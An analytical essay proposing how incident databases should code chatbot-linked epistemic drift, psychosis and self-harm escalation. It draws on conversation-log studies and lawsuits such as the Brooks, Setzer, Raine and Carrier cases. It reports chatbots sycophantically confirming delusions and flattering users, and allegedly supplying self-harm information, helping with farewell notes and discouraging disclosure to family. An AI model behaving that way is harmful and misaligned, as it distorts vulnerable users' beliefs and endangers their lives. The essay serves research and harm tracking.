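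Nielsen and Osler think epistemic drift leaves out something deeper, which they call existential drift, a gradual change in a person's sense of what is real and ordinary. They argue the world seems objective to us partly because other people see it too and sometimes correct us. A chatbot has no view of its own, but its agreement can feel like another person's. Someone with few human contacts may therefore feel that others share their world when nobody does. Some users would notice a growing gap between their world and everyone else's, but others would not.

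They call this account speculative and do not think existential drift is necessarily an illness. They compare it to life in a cult or a conspiracy group, except that those groups involve other people. The idea may describe the experience well, but coders can seldom apply it, because a news story or court filing rarely shows how real the world felt to someone.

### Where drift would become delusion

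Nielsen and Osler concede that the boundary between severe drift and psychosis is hard to draw. Three signs help.

The most important sign is fixity. The teacher would have crossed the boundary if no test, doctor or friend could make her consider that she might be wrong. Preoccupation is another sign. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population, and that preoccupation, conviction and distress distinguish people who are clinically ill more than the presence of such ideas does. The last sign is loss of function, for instance if she stopped eating properly or could no longer run her household.

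Preoccupation alone is not enough to code a case as possible psychosis, because Morrin and colleagues also describe it in epistemic drift, along with slow changes in behaviour that relatives or coworkers often notice first. Coders could reasonably treat a case as possible psychosis when the account shows fixity and at least one of the other signs. Morrin and colleagues also advise clinicians to record what happens during a break from the chatbot. Conviction sometimes weakens, and if it doesn't, the person may have an underlying vulnerability to psychosis.

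### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The largest study relevant to drift is *Who's in Charge?* (2026) by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, a team that included researchers at Anthropic. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Among other things, they rated the conversations on a four-level scale for "reality distortion potential", meaning the potential to lead the user to form distorted beliefs about reality.

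| Level | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a minor factual error pass |
| Moderate | Supports a questionable belief, fails to challenge a misperception or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms a delusional belief or supplies fabricated information |

To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. A small version of Claude discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger version rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since "mild" and "moderate" would count as a match. The top level also combines different kinds of problems, since a made-up legal citation could get the same rating as agreeing that there is a government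 plot.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations.

The most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement with something the user already believed. False precision was second, where the chatbot gave exact-sounding answers to questions that nobody could answer. Outright invention was rare. In one group of severe conversations, users described being watched or followed, and the chatbot replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users treated each reply as proof and went on to larger claims. Most of the conversations rated moderate or severe escalated this way, and users seldom tested what the chatbot told them.

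The flagged conversations were most often about an ordinary subject, what another person was thinking or feeling, even though that pattern looks like drift. A woman who reads that her boyfriend "is clearly a narcissist" has received an overconfident opinion, but it may not change how she judges evidence.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Interactions with moderate or severe reality distortion potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average where users had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice, often because, by their own account, they regretted it. User complaints are a poor way to find drift because people with a new false belief usually don't know that something went wrong, unlike people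 who regret a message they sent.

The ratings describe what the chatbot wrote, not whether it harmed the user, who might have ignored it, been joking or already held the belief for years. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential for harm to that created by a doctor's power over a patient, which exists even if the doctor never misuses it. They therefore looked separately for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as saying "you've opened my eyes" or acting on the belief. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100. Some users had ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions or confronted supposed conspirators.

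Sharma and colleagues consider this figure a likely minimum, because people rarely return to tell a chatbot what they did next. Dividing it by the severe rate would not give the risk posed by a severe conversation, because the search also covered moderate ones. Both rates count conversations, and one person can have dozens. Most importantly for drift, the researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether anyone's standards had changed over several weeks.

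### How false beliefs grow on both sides

Mehta and colleagues had long histories from the same people, which the Claude study lacked. They used 390,447 messages from 19 users who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They found these users through media contacts and a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model marked 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

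The researchers then modelled how one marked message changes the odds that later messages will be marked too. Each marked message gives a push of strength β, which fades at a rate λ, so that after *n* turns the remaining push is:

β × e^(−λn)

A push loses half its strength in ln 2 / λ turns, which is its half-life. The table gives strength and average influence in log-odds, so an influence of 1.09 roughly triples the odds that a message will endorse a delusion.

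| Path of influence | Initial strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average influence in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message has a very strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect almost disappears within three turns. The chatbot's effect on the user starts weaker but lasts longer. The largest average influence is the chatbot's on itself, as it tends to keep endorsing ideas it has already endorsed. When the researchers removed the path from chatbot to user, the model fitted the data much less well, which counts against the view that chatbots only echo what users would have written anyway.

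The result is still weaker evidence than an experiment would give. It shows that one side's messages help predict the other's, but a shared cause, such as a return to an exciting topic, could explain some of that pattern. The logs came only from people who had become seriously deluded, so they cannot show how often the same loop starts and then fades. The labels are also uncertain. Kappa among the human raters was 0.60 for chatbot messages and 0.53 for users' messages, even though they only had to judge one message at a time, with the three before it as context. Judging a change in someone's standards over two months will probably be harder.

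### Is drift reportable at all?

A serious argument for keeping drift out of incident databases is that it isn't an event with a date. Editors need at least an approximate date to match an incident with other reports and with the version of the product in use. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues expect that people will usually be unaware of drift while it is happening, so even the person concerned may be unable to say when it began.

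The other objection is political. Before a coder can record that someone has lost touch with shared standards, somebody has to decide whose standards count. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", partly because they wanted to reform society. Accepted knowledge can also be wrong, as when most doctors in the early 1980s dismissed the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Mehta and colleagues warn that automatic labels for delusional messages could lead to stigma, surveillance or restrictions on people's accounts, and say their own method is unfit for screening the population.

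Supporters of reporting can point to harms from long exposure, which safety systems already monitor. Noise damages hearing over years, so the damage has no single date. American employers with noisy workplaces therefore test workers' hearing every year and compare the results with an earlier baseline. An average loss of 10 decibels at certain pitches counts as a significant shift, which can be recorded under the date of the test. Vecchione and colleagues argue that chatbot safety checks designed for crises miss harms that build up over weeks of use.

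The comparison with hearing loss answers the objection about dates, since a database could date an incident from the day someone first recognised the change. But hearing tests depend on a baseline and an agreed unit, and nobody measures people's standards of evidence before they open a chatbot account. Old messages in a chat log are a partial substitute for that baseline. The comparison also doesn't answer the political objection, because losing your hearing is bad for you whatever you believe, while changing your mind may not be.

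A better way to keep coders from recording opinions they merely dislike is to require a damaging act, such as resigning from a job, stopping a treatment or emptying a savings account. These acts can be dated, and they can cause damage that people on all sides would recognise. The requirement removes most of the cases based on dislike, but not all, because people with sound reasons also do such things. The incident report must therefore also show a change in how the person handled evidence.

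On balance, drift should count as an incident only if it leads to a damaging act and the definition is narrow enough to pass a test on difficult cases. A well-documented example of drift without such an act could be recorded as a hazard.

### The recruiter and the butcher's daughter

*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how Allan Brooks, at home in Cobourg, Ontario, on 6 May 2025, asked ChatGPT a simple maths question for his eight-year-old son. Brooks is the Canadian whose mathematical theory raised the question of overvalued ideas in the discussion of psychosis. He told CTV News in an interview that ChatGPT soon began to "plant the seeds that I was a genius" (CP24, 2025).

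According to the OECD entry on the case, he spent 300 hours over 21 days talking with ChatGPT, or about 14 hours a day. HRD's *AI psychosis prompts calls for workplace accommodations* reports that he wrote 90,000 words. He came to believe that his formula could break the encryption behind global payments, help people talk to animals and power a levitation machine. Futurism reports that when he asked what was happening, ChatGPT told him, "You're changing reality — from your phone." When he once mistyped the theory's name, ChatGPT adopted the new spelling without comment. He wrote to warn security experts and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency.

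Brooks's belief collapsed when he tried the formula on Google's Gemini, which rejected it, according to the legal complaint described by The Logic. Gemini had not written any of the earlier messages, so it had no past agreement to stay consistent with. Brooks sued OpenAI in California in November 2025. In *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design*, Mach (2025) reports his allegations that he had no history of mental illness and suffered financial, reputational and emotional harm. Tech Justice Law, which represents him, says that his suit joined a coordinated group of cases in February 2026.

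He showed two of the three signs of delusion, since he was plainly preoccupied and his personal life suffered. The evidence on the third, fixity, is mixed. Hudon and Stip describe him as convinced despite outside evidence, but he tested the formula on Gemini and accepted its answer. People seldom give up a delusion after one contrary answer, though someone who is already recovering may be more willing to ask for one. Without a clinical record, a coder should mark psychosis as "undetermined" and consider epistemic drift.

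A definition of epistemic drift that includes Brooks should exclude someone who has only reached an unpopular conclusion. For example, it should exclude a butcher's daughter who discusses ethics with a chatbot most evenings for a year and decides that killing animals for food is gravely wrong.

| | Allan Brooks | The butcher's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as support | Mainly the chatbot's assurances | Books, friends' arguments and a visit to a farm |
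| Response to objections | Accepted Gemini's answer when he tested the formula on it | Can state the best ones and has changed her mind on some points |
| Act | Warned government agencies | Left the family shop |
| Cost | Alleged loss of money and reputation, and distress | Lost her income and quarrelled with her parents |

She may well have lost more by her choice than he did by his. A definition based on unusual beliefs, extensive discussion with a chatbot and acts that lead to loss would include her. She is excluded because her way of weighing evidence stayed sound.

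Suppose she had talked only to the chatbot, which always agreed with her, and had avoided everyone who disagreed. Her standards would look much more like his, and a coder might record a moral conviction as an injury. The safest solution is to limit the category to factual claims that evidence could settle, such as whether a formula breaks encryption. A public database should accept this limit even though it will miss some people whose moral or religious views a chatbot has distorted.

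### A working case definition

An event counts as epistemic drift if the account supports all four of these facts:

1. The person discussed a factual claim with a chatbot repeatedly over at least a week.
2. During that time their way of judging evidence about the claim became looser, for example because they began to treat the chatbot's agreement as proof or to reject checks they had once trusted.
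3. They acted on the claim, at a time that the account dates at least roughly.
4. The act damaged their health, finances, work or relationships, or harmed someone else.

The one-week minimum is provisional. Someone other than the affected person may report the damage, because Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted a distorted belief still held it and expressed no regret.

| Level of certainty | Example |
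|---|---|
| 1 | Dated logs show a man first asking for independent checks on an investment theory and later dismissing them because the chatbot agrees, and bank records show the savings he then lost |
| 2 | A woman's chat log shows the same change, and she describes in detail the treatment she stopped and how her health suffered |
| 3 | A husband describes how his wife used to check such claims, how that changed and what she lost by acting on one, but has no records |

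Brooks's case would probably reach Level 2, because his messages document the conversations and the warnings he sent, but the evidence for much of the damage is his own account.

Coders should exclude a single false answer that someone believed, an ordinary change of opinion, and fiction or role-play that the person knew was invented. Mehta and colleagues note that some conversations seemed to begin as role-play and turn into real belief, so coders should read each conversation to the end. If the evidence establishes a delusion, coders should record the event only under chatbot-associated psychosis. If coders cannot agree on the second fact, the database should drop the category and record only the act and its consequences.

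### When to use surveys and logs instead

Even with a good definition, incident reports will record only the few cases that end in visible damage. They cannot show how common drift is, whether it is increasing, or whether most people recover. Answering those questions requires studies that include people who came to no harm.

Surveys work well for changes that people can report without recognising them as drift. Researchers could ask the same people every few months how they would check a surprising claim and whom they would trust. Asking them directly whether a chatbot has distorted their beliefs would be useless. Random assignment would help separate cause from effect. Vecchione and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and left them overconfident, with effects that lasted at least a week.

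Log studies are better than incident reports for finding out what chatbots do. To measure drift itself, researchers would have to follow consenting users across many conversations, which neither Sharma's team nor the maintainers of a news-based database can do. Comparing products is easier, because Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, and another company could apply them to its own chatbot and report the rate per thousand conversations. Incident counts can't be used for that comparison, because a product with twice as many reports may have twice as many users.

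## Self-harm escalation

A suicide attempt is easier to record than epistemic drift because it usually has a date. A chatbot's role in the attempt is harder to determine. A headline such as "chatbot drove teenager to suicide" combines what happened to the person with what the software did, and if a database stores it in a single field, analysts cannot separate the two later.

The person may have had suicidal thoughts, prepared for a suicide attempt, attempted suicide, died by suicide, or injured themselves without wanting to die. C-CASA already defines these outcomes. The chatbot may have encouraged self-harm, supplied information about it, discouraged the person from talking to others, missed a warning, or offered help. Three of the cases in the grid below come from the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot users experiencing suicidal ideation* page, and the fourth is invented.

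| | Chatbot reportedly supplied harmful information | Chatbot reportedly missed a warning |
|---|---|---|
| The person died | Adam Raine, 16 | Sophie Rottenberg, who received sympathetic advice and help with a farewell note |
| The person survived | Invented: a man receives such information, takes fright and rings his sister | A user in acute distress who wrote a suicide letter in ChatGPT and got little safety advice |

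With only an outcome field, a database would record the two deaths the same way, although one points to information the chatbot should have withheld and the other to distress it should have recognised. If it had only a conduct field, it would not distinguish Rottenberg's death from the invented case of the man who survived. A database that relies on news would probably miss cases like that man's, so its records cannot be used to estimate how often harmful replies end in death.

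Coders should be able to tick several kinds of conduct for one event and note who alleges or disputes each.

### Baselines and dates

To show that someone got worse, an incident report needs a baseline and at least one later observation, both at least roughly dated. Suppose a student tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts in October and attempts suicide in January. The attempt is an escalation if she had the same thoughts all summer, before she started using the chatbot, but it may be part of the same crisis if she had already attempted suicide twice that summer. The best baseline comes from before the chatbot use, but few reports include one, so the first dated observation during the use will often have to serve as the baseline.

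Self-injury without suicidal intent differs from a suicide attempt in more than severity. Some people injure themselves for years without wanting to die. Self-injury escalates if it becomes more frequent or more dangerous, or if the person begins to want to die.

As with delusions, suicidal thoughts may be much older than their first mention in a chat log, so someone who is only disclosing more can seem to be getting worse. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026) adds that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Suicide preparations and attempts are therefore better evidence of escalation than darker or more frequent messages.

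When only the death is known, the coder should enter "death" as the outcome and "undetermined" for escalation, because the person may have been in equal danger for years before using a chatbot, or may have died with almost no warning. If coders always assumed a decline, every suicide by a chatbot user would count as an escalation. The case still adds to the count of deaths, and an editor can update it if an inquest or a chat log shows the person's condition at an earlier date.

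### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to fictional personas. She alleged that he had a months-long emotional and sexual relationship with one of these personas, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. None of the five kinds of conduct covers a sexualised relationship with a child, so the field also needs an "other" option with room for a description.

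Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the terms are undisclosed and that the filings contain no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. The settlement did not establish whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death, and companies settle for many reasons, so a coder should leave Garcia's claims marked as allegations.

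Setzer's death also appears in more than one database record. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 951* covers chatbots that allegedly posed as therapists, and it describes him as having died after talking to an "AI therapist". According to the editor's note, early reporting focused on a *Game of Thrones* character, and his own case is Incident 826. Anyone who adds up the two records will count his death twice and link one of those counts to therapist impersonation, which is doubtful in his case.

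If a coder has only a short news story that gives the months of use and the date of death, they code escalation as "undetermined". Garcia's complaint or the logs might include the earlier date.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025) dates his first conversations about suicidal thoughts to January 2025 and his earlier suicide attempts to March. Fortune (2025), reporting on the complaint, puts the first conversations in December. Both dates come before the attempts, so the difference does not affect the coding, but the form should record each date with its source.

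The replies in this table are from OpenAI's November 2025 answer to the complaint, as reported by Claims Journal (2025) and MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

| Question | What his parents allege | What OpenAI replies |
|---|---|---|
| What did ChatGPT do? | Gave details of methods and validated his attempts | Directed him to seek help more than 100 times |
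| Did it cut him off from others? | At times it discouraged him from telling his family | He told it that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted |
| How was he beforehand? | He began with homework and later confided in it | He had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it |
| Did it cause his death? | Design choices and failed safeguards contributed | No |

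Apart from those in the last row, these statements could all be true. A chatbot can point someone to a crisis line a hundred times and also give him dangerous information, and a boy can ask people for help even after a chatbot advises against it. If OpenAI is right about the earlier years, his baseline was recurring suicidal thoughts. The attempts in March would still be an escalation unless he had made earlier attempts.

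Word counts from the log are weaker evidence than they seem. Fortune reports that he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. But a reply that recommends a suicide helpline also mentions suicide, so the larger number includes an unknown share of helpful replies. OpenAI's figure of 100 has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out everything else the chatbot wrote. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

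No court has ruled on these claims. *Order Re* (2026), a court order on coordinating lawsuits over ChatGPT, lists the Raine case among them. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman of San Francisco appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

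The OECD's automated monitor later stated as fact what it had first reported as an allegation. OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) includes an explanation that describes ChatGPT's use as "alleged to have directly contributed" to the death. Eight months later, OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) says its use "directly led to" the death, although no judge or jury had made such a finding in between. A form with separate fields for allegations, replies and findings would make this kind of slip easier to spot.

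### Alice Carrier and the failure to intervene

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died on 2 July 2025. Her mother, Kristie, sued OpenAI on 11 June 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1535* (2026), she alleges that ChatGPT behaved like a friend or therapist, criticised crisis hotlines, validated thoughts of self-harm and failed to trigger human review. The court has not ruled on these allegations. The case will join the coordinated proceeding, according to *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI*, a statement from the Social Media Victims Law Center, one of the groups representing Kristie.

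The complaint provides an unusually early baseline. PPC Land reports that Carrier asked ChatGPT how to deal with suicidal thoughts in March 2024, 16 months before her death. Her mother's lawyers describe further conversations about suicide in her last months and more serious ones in her last days. However, the 2024 exchange was with a model older than GPT-4o, the model at issue in the lawsuit. The form should therefore record which version the person was using on each recorded date.

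"Failed to intervene" can mean that the chatbot didn't suggest help, that the company's monitoring software didn't recognise the danger, or that the software recognised it but nobody acted. Kristie Carrier alleges that the system never flagged her daughter's conversations, according to JURIST's *Canada mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* (2026). But in the Raine case, Fortune reports that OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content. If Carrier is right, better detection might have helped her daughter, but it would have done little for Raine unless somebody had responded to the alerts.

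Mehrotra, a doctor and professor of public health at Brown University, told Fortune (2025) that doctors must intervene when a patient seems at high risk, and can have the patient held against their will. Chatbots have no such responsibility. If the account supports it, a coder can record that no human reviewed the conversations, and let courts and regulators decide whether one should have.

The OECD's *Canadian Mother Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Role in Daughter's Suicide* (2026) likewise presents an allegation as fact. It places the incident in San Francisco, where Kristie Carrier filed the lawsuit.

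### Is a chatbot's presence enough?

Some would count any suicide that followed conversations with a chatbot about suicide as an incident. Unlike a diary, a chatbot answers, and its developer can change how it answers, so investigators could learn from a case even if nobody did anything wrong. Waiting for proof of causation would also leave the database empty for years, because the lawsuits are moving slowly. Drug regulators record adverse events without such proof.

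Reverse causation, the main objection in cases of psychosis, also applies to self-harm, because people in crisis confide in whatever is at hand. The Decoder cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week in late 2025, show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. Some of them would die whatever the chatbot wrote. Similarly, MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* reports that roughly half of the people who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder, but that doesn't mean treatment caused their deaths.

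Chatbots may also help some of these people. Mehrotra believes that far more Americans now turn to chatbots than to mental health specialists for guidance, and does not want chatbots to refuse every question that contains the word "suicide". If a database counted every conversation before a death against the product, companies would have a reason to end any conversation about suicide at once. Morrin and colleagues think an abrupt refusal could itself do harm. They cite research on crisis lines, where people often improve during supported contact and an unplanned disconnection can interrupt that improvement. They acknowledge that this does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

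I think the argument for recording these deaths is sound, but a death should not count as an escalation just because the person had been using a chatbot. A database can record the case, code the outcome and wait before deciding whether to count it. It should count an escalation only when the person got worse while using the chatbot and the conversations had some bearing on the decline. Even then, the count does not show that the chatbot made the person worse. The conduct field should include an "offered help" option to distinguish cases in which the chatbot repeatedly urged someone to call a friend from those in which it told them to keep quiet.

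### Judging the whole conversation

Most safety tests grade a single reply, often the last one in a short script. Morrin and colleagues argue that the tests should assess the whole conversation, for three main reasons. Serious harm often develops over hundreds of exchanges in days or weeks. Signs of a developing relationship, such as talk of closeness, tend to appear after the second exchange and then build up. Models can also get worse as a conversation gets longer, which a short test will miss. They liken grading only the output to offering help for alcohol problems only to people who are already visibly jaundiced.

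They recommend that testers score every turn and report when the first warning sign appeared, how early the chatbot offered help and whether it kept doing so. One existing test takes this approach with 12-turn scenarios, scoring how far the chatbot confirms a delusion, how far it enables harm and how often it intervenes. The final reply still matters when the danger is immediate.

Their paper argues for a research programme and contains no new experiment. They acknowledge that transcripts alone, however long, cannot show what happened to the user. They want researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain and agitated they feel, then check their sleep and behaviour. With consent, clinicians could also link donated transcripts to hospital records.

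A log may end with a helpline number after weeks of replies that discouraged the person from talking to anyone, or it may contain one terrible message after months of good advice. Incident coders should therefore date each kind of conduct, at least roughly, and read what came before and after any quoted extract.

### How models respond over long conversations

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. In October 2025 it published a test that used conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. Morrin and colleagues report that the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation lengthened, while the October version stayed more stable. In December 2025 Anthropic published results from a test that apparently ran for 15 turns, but it gave only overall scores, so readers could not see whether its models' responses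 got worse as the conversations went on.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that, in independent tests that year, six major models generally coped with explicit suicide risk but did worse when the signs were less clear. The company mpathic ran the tests using 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by fifty clinicians. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* reports that another independent team ran 810 simulated conversations of at most 10 turns with nine chatbots that year and found that the chatbots could reinforce harmful patterns in vulnerable users.

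Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit, ran the largest of these tests, simulating more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. This behaviour resembles what Sophie Rottenberg's logs reportedly contained.

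Models have clearly improved at avoiding open encouragement, so a database should not assume that reports about GPT-4o describe current products. The evidence on long conversations is more limited. Even a 40-turn conversation is short compared with months of daily use, and simulated users cannot show whether a real person would have come to harm. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, which may help with the problem of length.

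### A working case definition

An event counts as self-harm escalation if the account supports all three of these facts:

1. Between two points that the account dates at least roughly, the person's suicidal thinking or self-injury became more serious.
2. The later point fell within a period of chatbot use.
3. During that period the person and the chatbot exchanged messages about self-harm, or about the distress or beliefs behind it.

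"More serious" covers a move from thoughts to preparations, or from either to an attempt or death. It also covers new or more definite suicidal thoughts, and self-injury that becomes more frequent or dangerous. As with psychosis, an incident can qualify even if the chatbot's replies were not harmful.

| Level of certainty | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 | Dated logs show a woman's passing thoughts in May becoming a plan in July, and hospital records document her attempt in August |
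| 2 | A coroner's report confirms a man's death, and his father describes in detail, with approximate dates, the worsening messages he read on his son's phone |
| 3 | A friend gives a detailed account of when a student's suicidal thoughts began, how they grew and what he discussed with a chatbot, but has no records |

A coder who can read the transcripts could place Raine's case at Level 1, even though the two sides dispute the cause of his death. Carrier's case would probably reach Level 2 on the current public record.

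Coders should exclude suicidal thoughts that did not change while the person was using the chatbot, fiction the person knew was fiction, and chatbot use unrelated to the person's distress. A story with no detail beyond "died by suicide after using ChatGPT" belongs at Level 4.

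## Who reports, and what each kind of reporter can know

Nobody who reports a chatbot incident sees all of it. In the invented case of the man who believed that a chatbot had chosen him to save the world, his sister knows that he stopped sleeping but has probably read few of his messages. The hospital has his diagnosis and medical history. The company has the conversations but may never learn that he went to hospital. The brother knows best what the chatbot meant to him, but he may not think anything is wrong while he is ill.

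| Source | Usually knows | Often misses |
|---|---|---|
| User | Private thoughts, habits and the chatbot's replies | Their own loss of insight |
| Relative | Changes in behaviour and damage to family life | Most of the conversations |
| Clinician | Symptoms, earlier illness and medicines | Chatbot use that nobody asked about |
| Company | Messages, dates, model versions and user numbers | Diagnoses and events offline |
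| Journalist | The family's or lawyers' account, often with chat extracts | Medical records and less dramatic harms |
| Court | Logs and records that each side has to hand over | Harms that nobody sues over |

### 185 accounts from users and relatives

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how users' and relatives' reports differ. The Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by chatbot harms, collected accounts through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. It removed direct identifiers and passed them to researchers at King's College London, who discarded duplicates and accounts with too little detail. This left 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

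Pairs of raters with clinical experience then coded each account, and a third rater settled disagreements. The raters marked each feature as "present", "possibly mentioned", "not mentioned" or "explicitly absent". They judged delusions present in 102 accounts (55%). Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 persecutory ones, and in 50 the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs.

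| Feature coded as present | Users' accounts | Relatives' and others' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| First presentation of a mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Compulsive chatbot use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
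| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |

The two columns are not paired accounts of the same people, so the gaps do not show users and relatives disagreeing about the same events. Some of the gaps may come from differences in the questions. The relatives' form asked directly whether the person had become isolated and listed isolation again among the harms to tick. It did not ask about earlier diagnoses, which probably explains most of the gap in the last row. That gap therefore does not show that the people whom relatives reported had been much healthier beforehand.

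The gap in loss of insight is harder to explain this way, because the relatives' form had no direct question about it. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in an acute delusional episode may not recognise their experiences as delusions, and that relatives may report more severe or conspicuous cases. All eight accounts that described a recovery came from users, perhaps because people often recognise a delusion only after it fades.

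Users were more likely than relatives to describe things that happen in private, such as compulsive use and a chatbot's encouragement of harm. Both groups reported hospital admission, which is hard for either to miss, at almost the same rate. A database that relied on relatives would probably undercount dependence, while one that relied on users would miss many people who are still deluded.

### Which answers raters could agree on

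Morrin and colleagues also published the raters' agreement on each item before the third rater stepped in.

| Item | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 100% | 1.00 |
| Self-harm | 99.5% | 0.92 |
| Loss of sleep | 93.5% | 0.80 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 96.8% | 0.77 |
| Admission to hospital | 89.2% | 0.74 |
| Intensive use | 82.7% | 0.59 |
| Delusions | 70.8% | 0.52 |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 73.5% | 0.52 |
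| Chatbot encouraged harm | 83.8% | 0.44 |
| First presentation of a mental illness | 74.1% | 0.35 |
| Recovery | 77.8% | 0.35 |
| Harm to others | 93.5% | 0.27 |

Agreement was much lower on harm to others (kappa 0.27) than on self-harm (0.92). Rarity alone cannot explain the gap, because the final coding found harm to others in five accounts and self-harm in four. A more likely reason is that "harm to others" is vague. It could mean an assault, a threat, a neglected child or a frightened wife. A form would do better to ask who was hurt, how, and whether the police became involved.

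"First presentation of a mental illness" requires a rater to decide that the person has a mental illness and has never had one before. Few short accounts contain enough evidence for either. The form can instead record whether and when a clinician made a diagnosis, leaving the conclusion to an assessor. "Recovery" has a similar problem, and the date symptoms were last present would be easier to code.

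The kappa of 0.52 for delusions is close to the 0.53 that Mehta's team obtained for users' chat messages. Morrin and colleagues attribute the 0.52 to brief accounts that did not always describe how firmly the person held the belief or whether they could question it. The case definition for psychosis depends on these details, so the form needs a question about what happened when someone disagreed with the person. The relatives' form had a box marked "delusions", but a tick there does not provide enough detail.

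Coders working from a short account can fill in the fields for death, self-harm, hospital admission and sleep loss most reliably. Even for these fields, coders can agree on an account that is inaccurate, and nobody checked the accounts against medical records or chat logs. The sample was also self-selected, because everyone in it already believed that a chatbot had done harm. The Human Line Project's chief executive and two researchers with OpenAI funding for other work co-wrote the study, though the King's team did the coding independently.

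### Newspapers and the deaths of young people

News coverage gives a very different picture of who comes to harm. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 English and French articles about 36 cases, published between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric admission. By comparison, relatives and others in the King's College data reported four suicides in 90 accounts.

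Among articles with a known age and severity, 19 of the 21 about minors described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. These figures count articles, so a death reported in ten newspapers counts ten times. The abstract calls the 61 articles "cases", although the review found only 36 cases. The figures do not show that chatbots are more dangerous to teenagers than to adults. Only 13 of the 185 people in the King's College data were under 18, but those data came from a support group's website, which may reach few teenagers.

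Lawsuits probably explain part of this pattern. Of the 45 articles with information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Chung and colleagues point out that a legal complaint gives a journalist identifiable people, a structured story and documents to quote. Families are also more likely to sue over a death than over a lost year at university.

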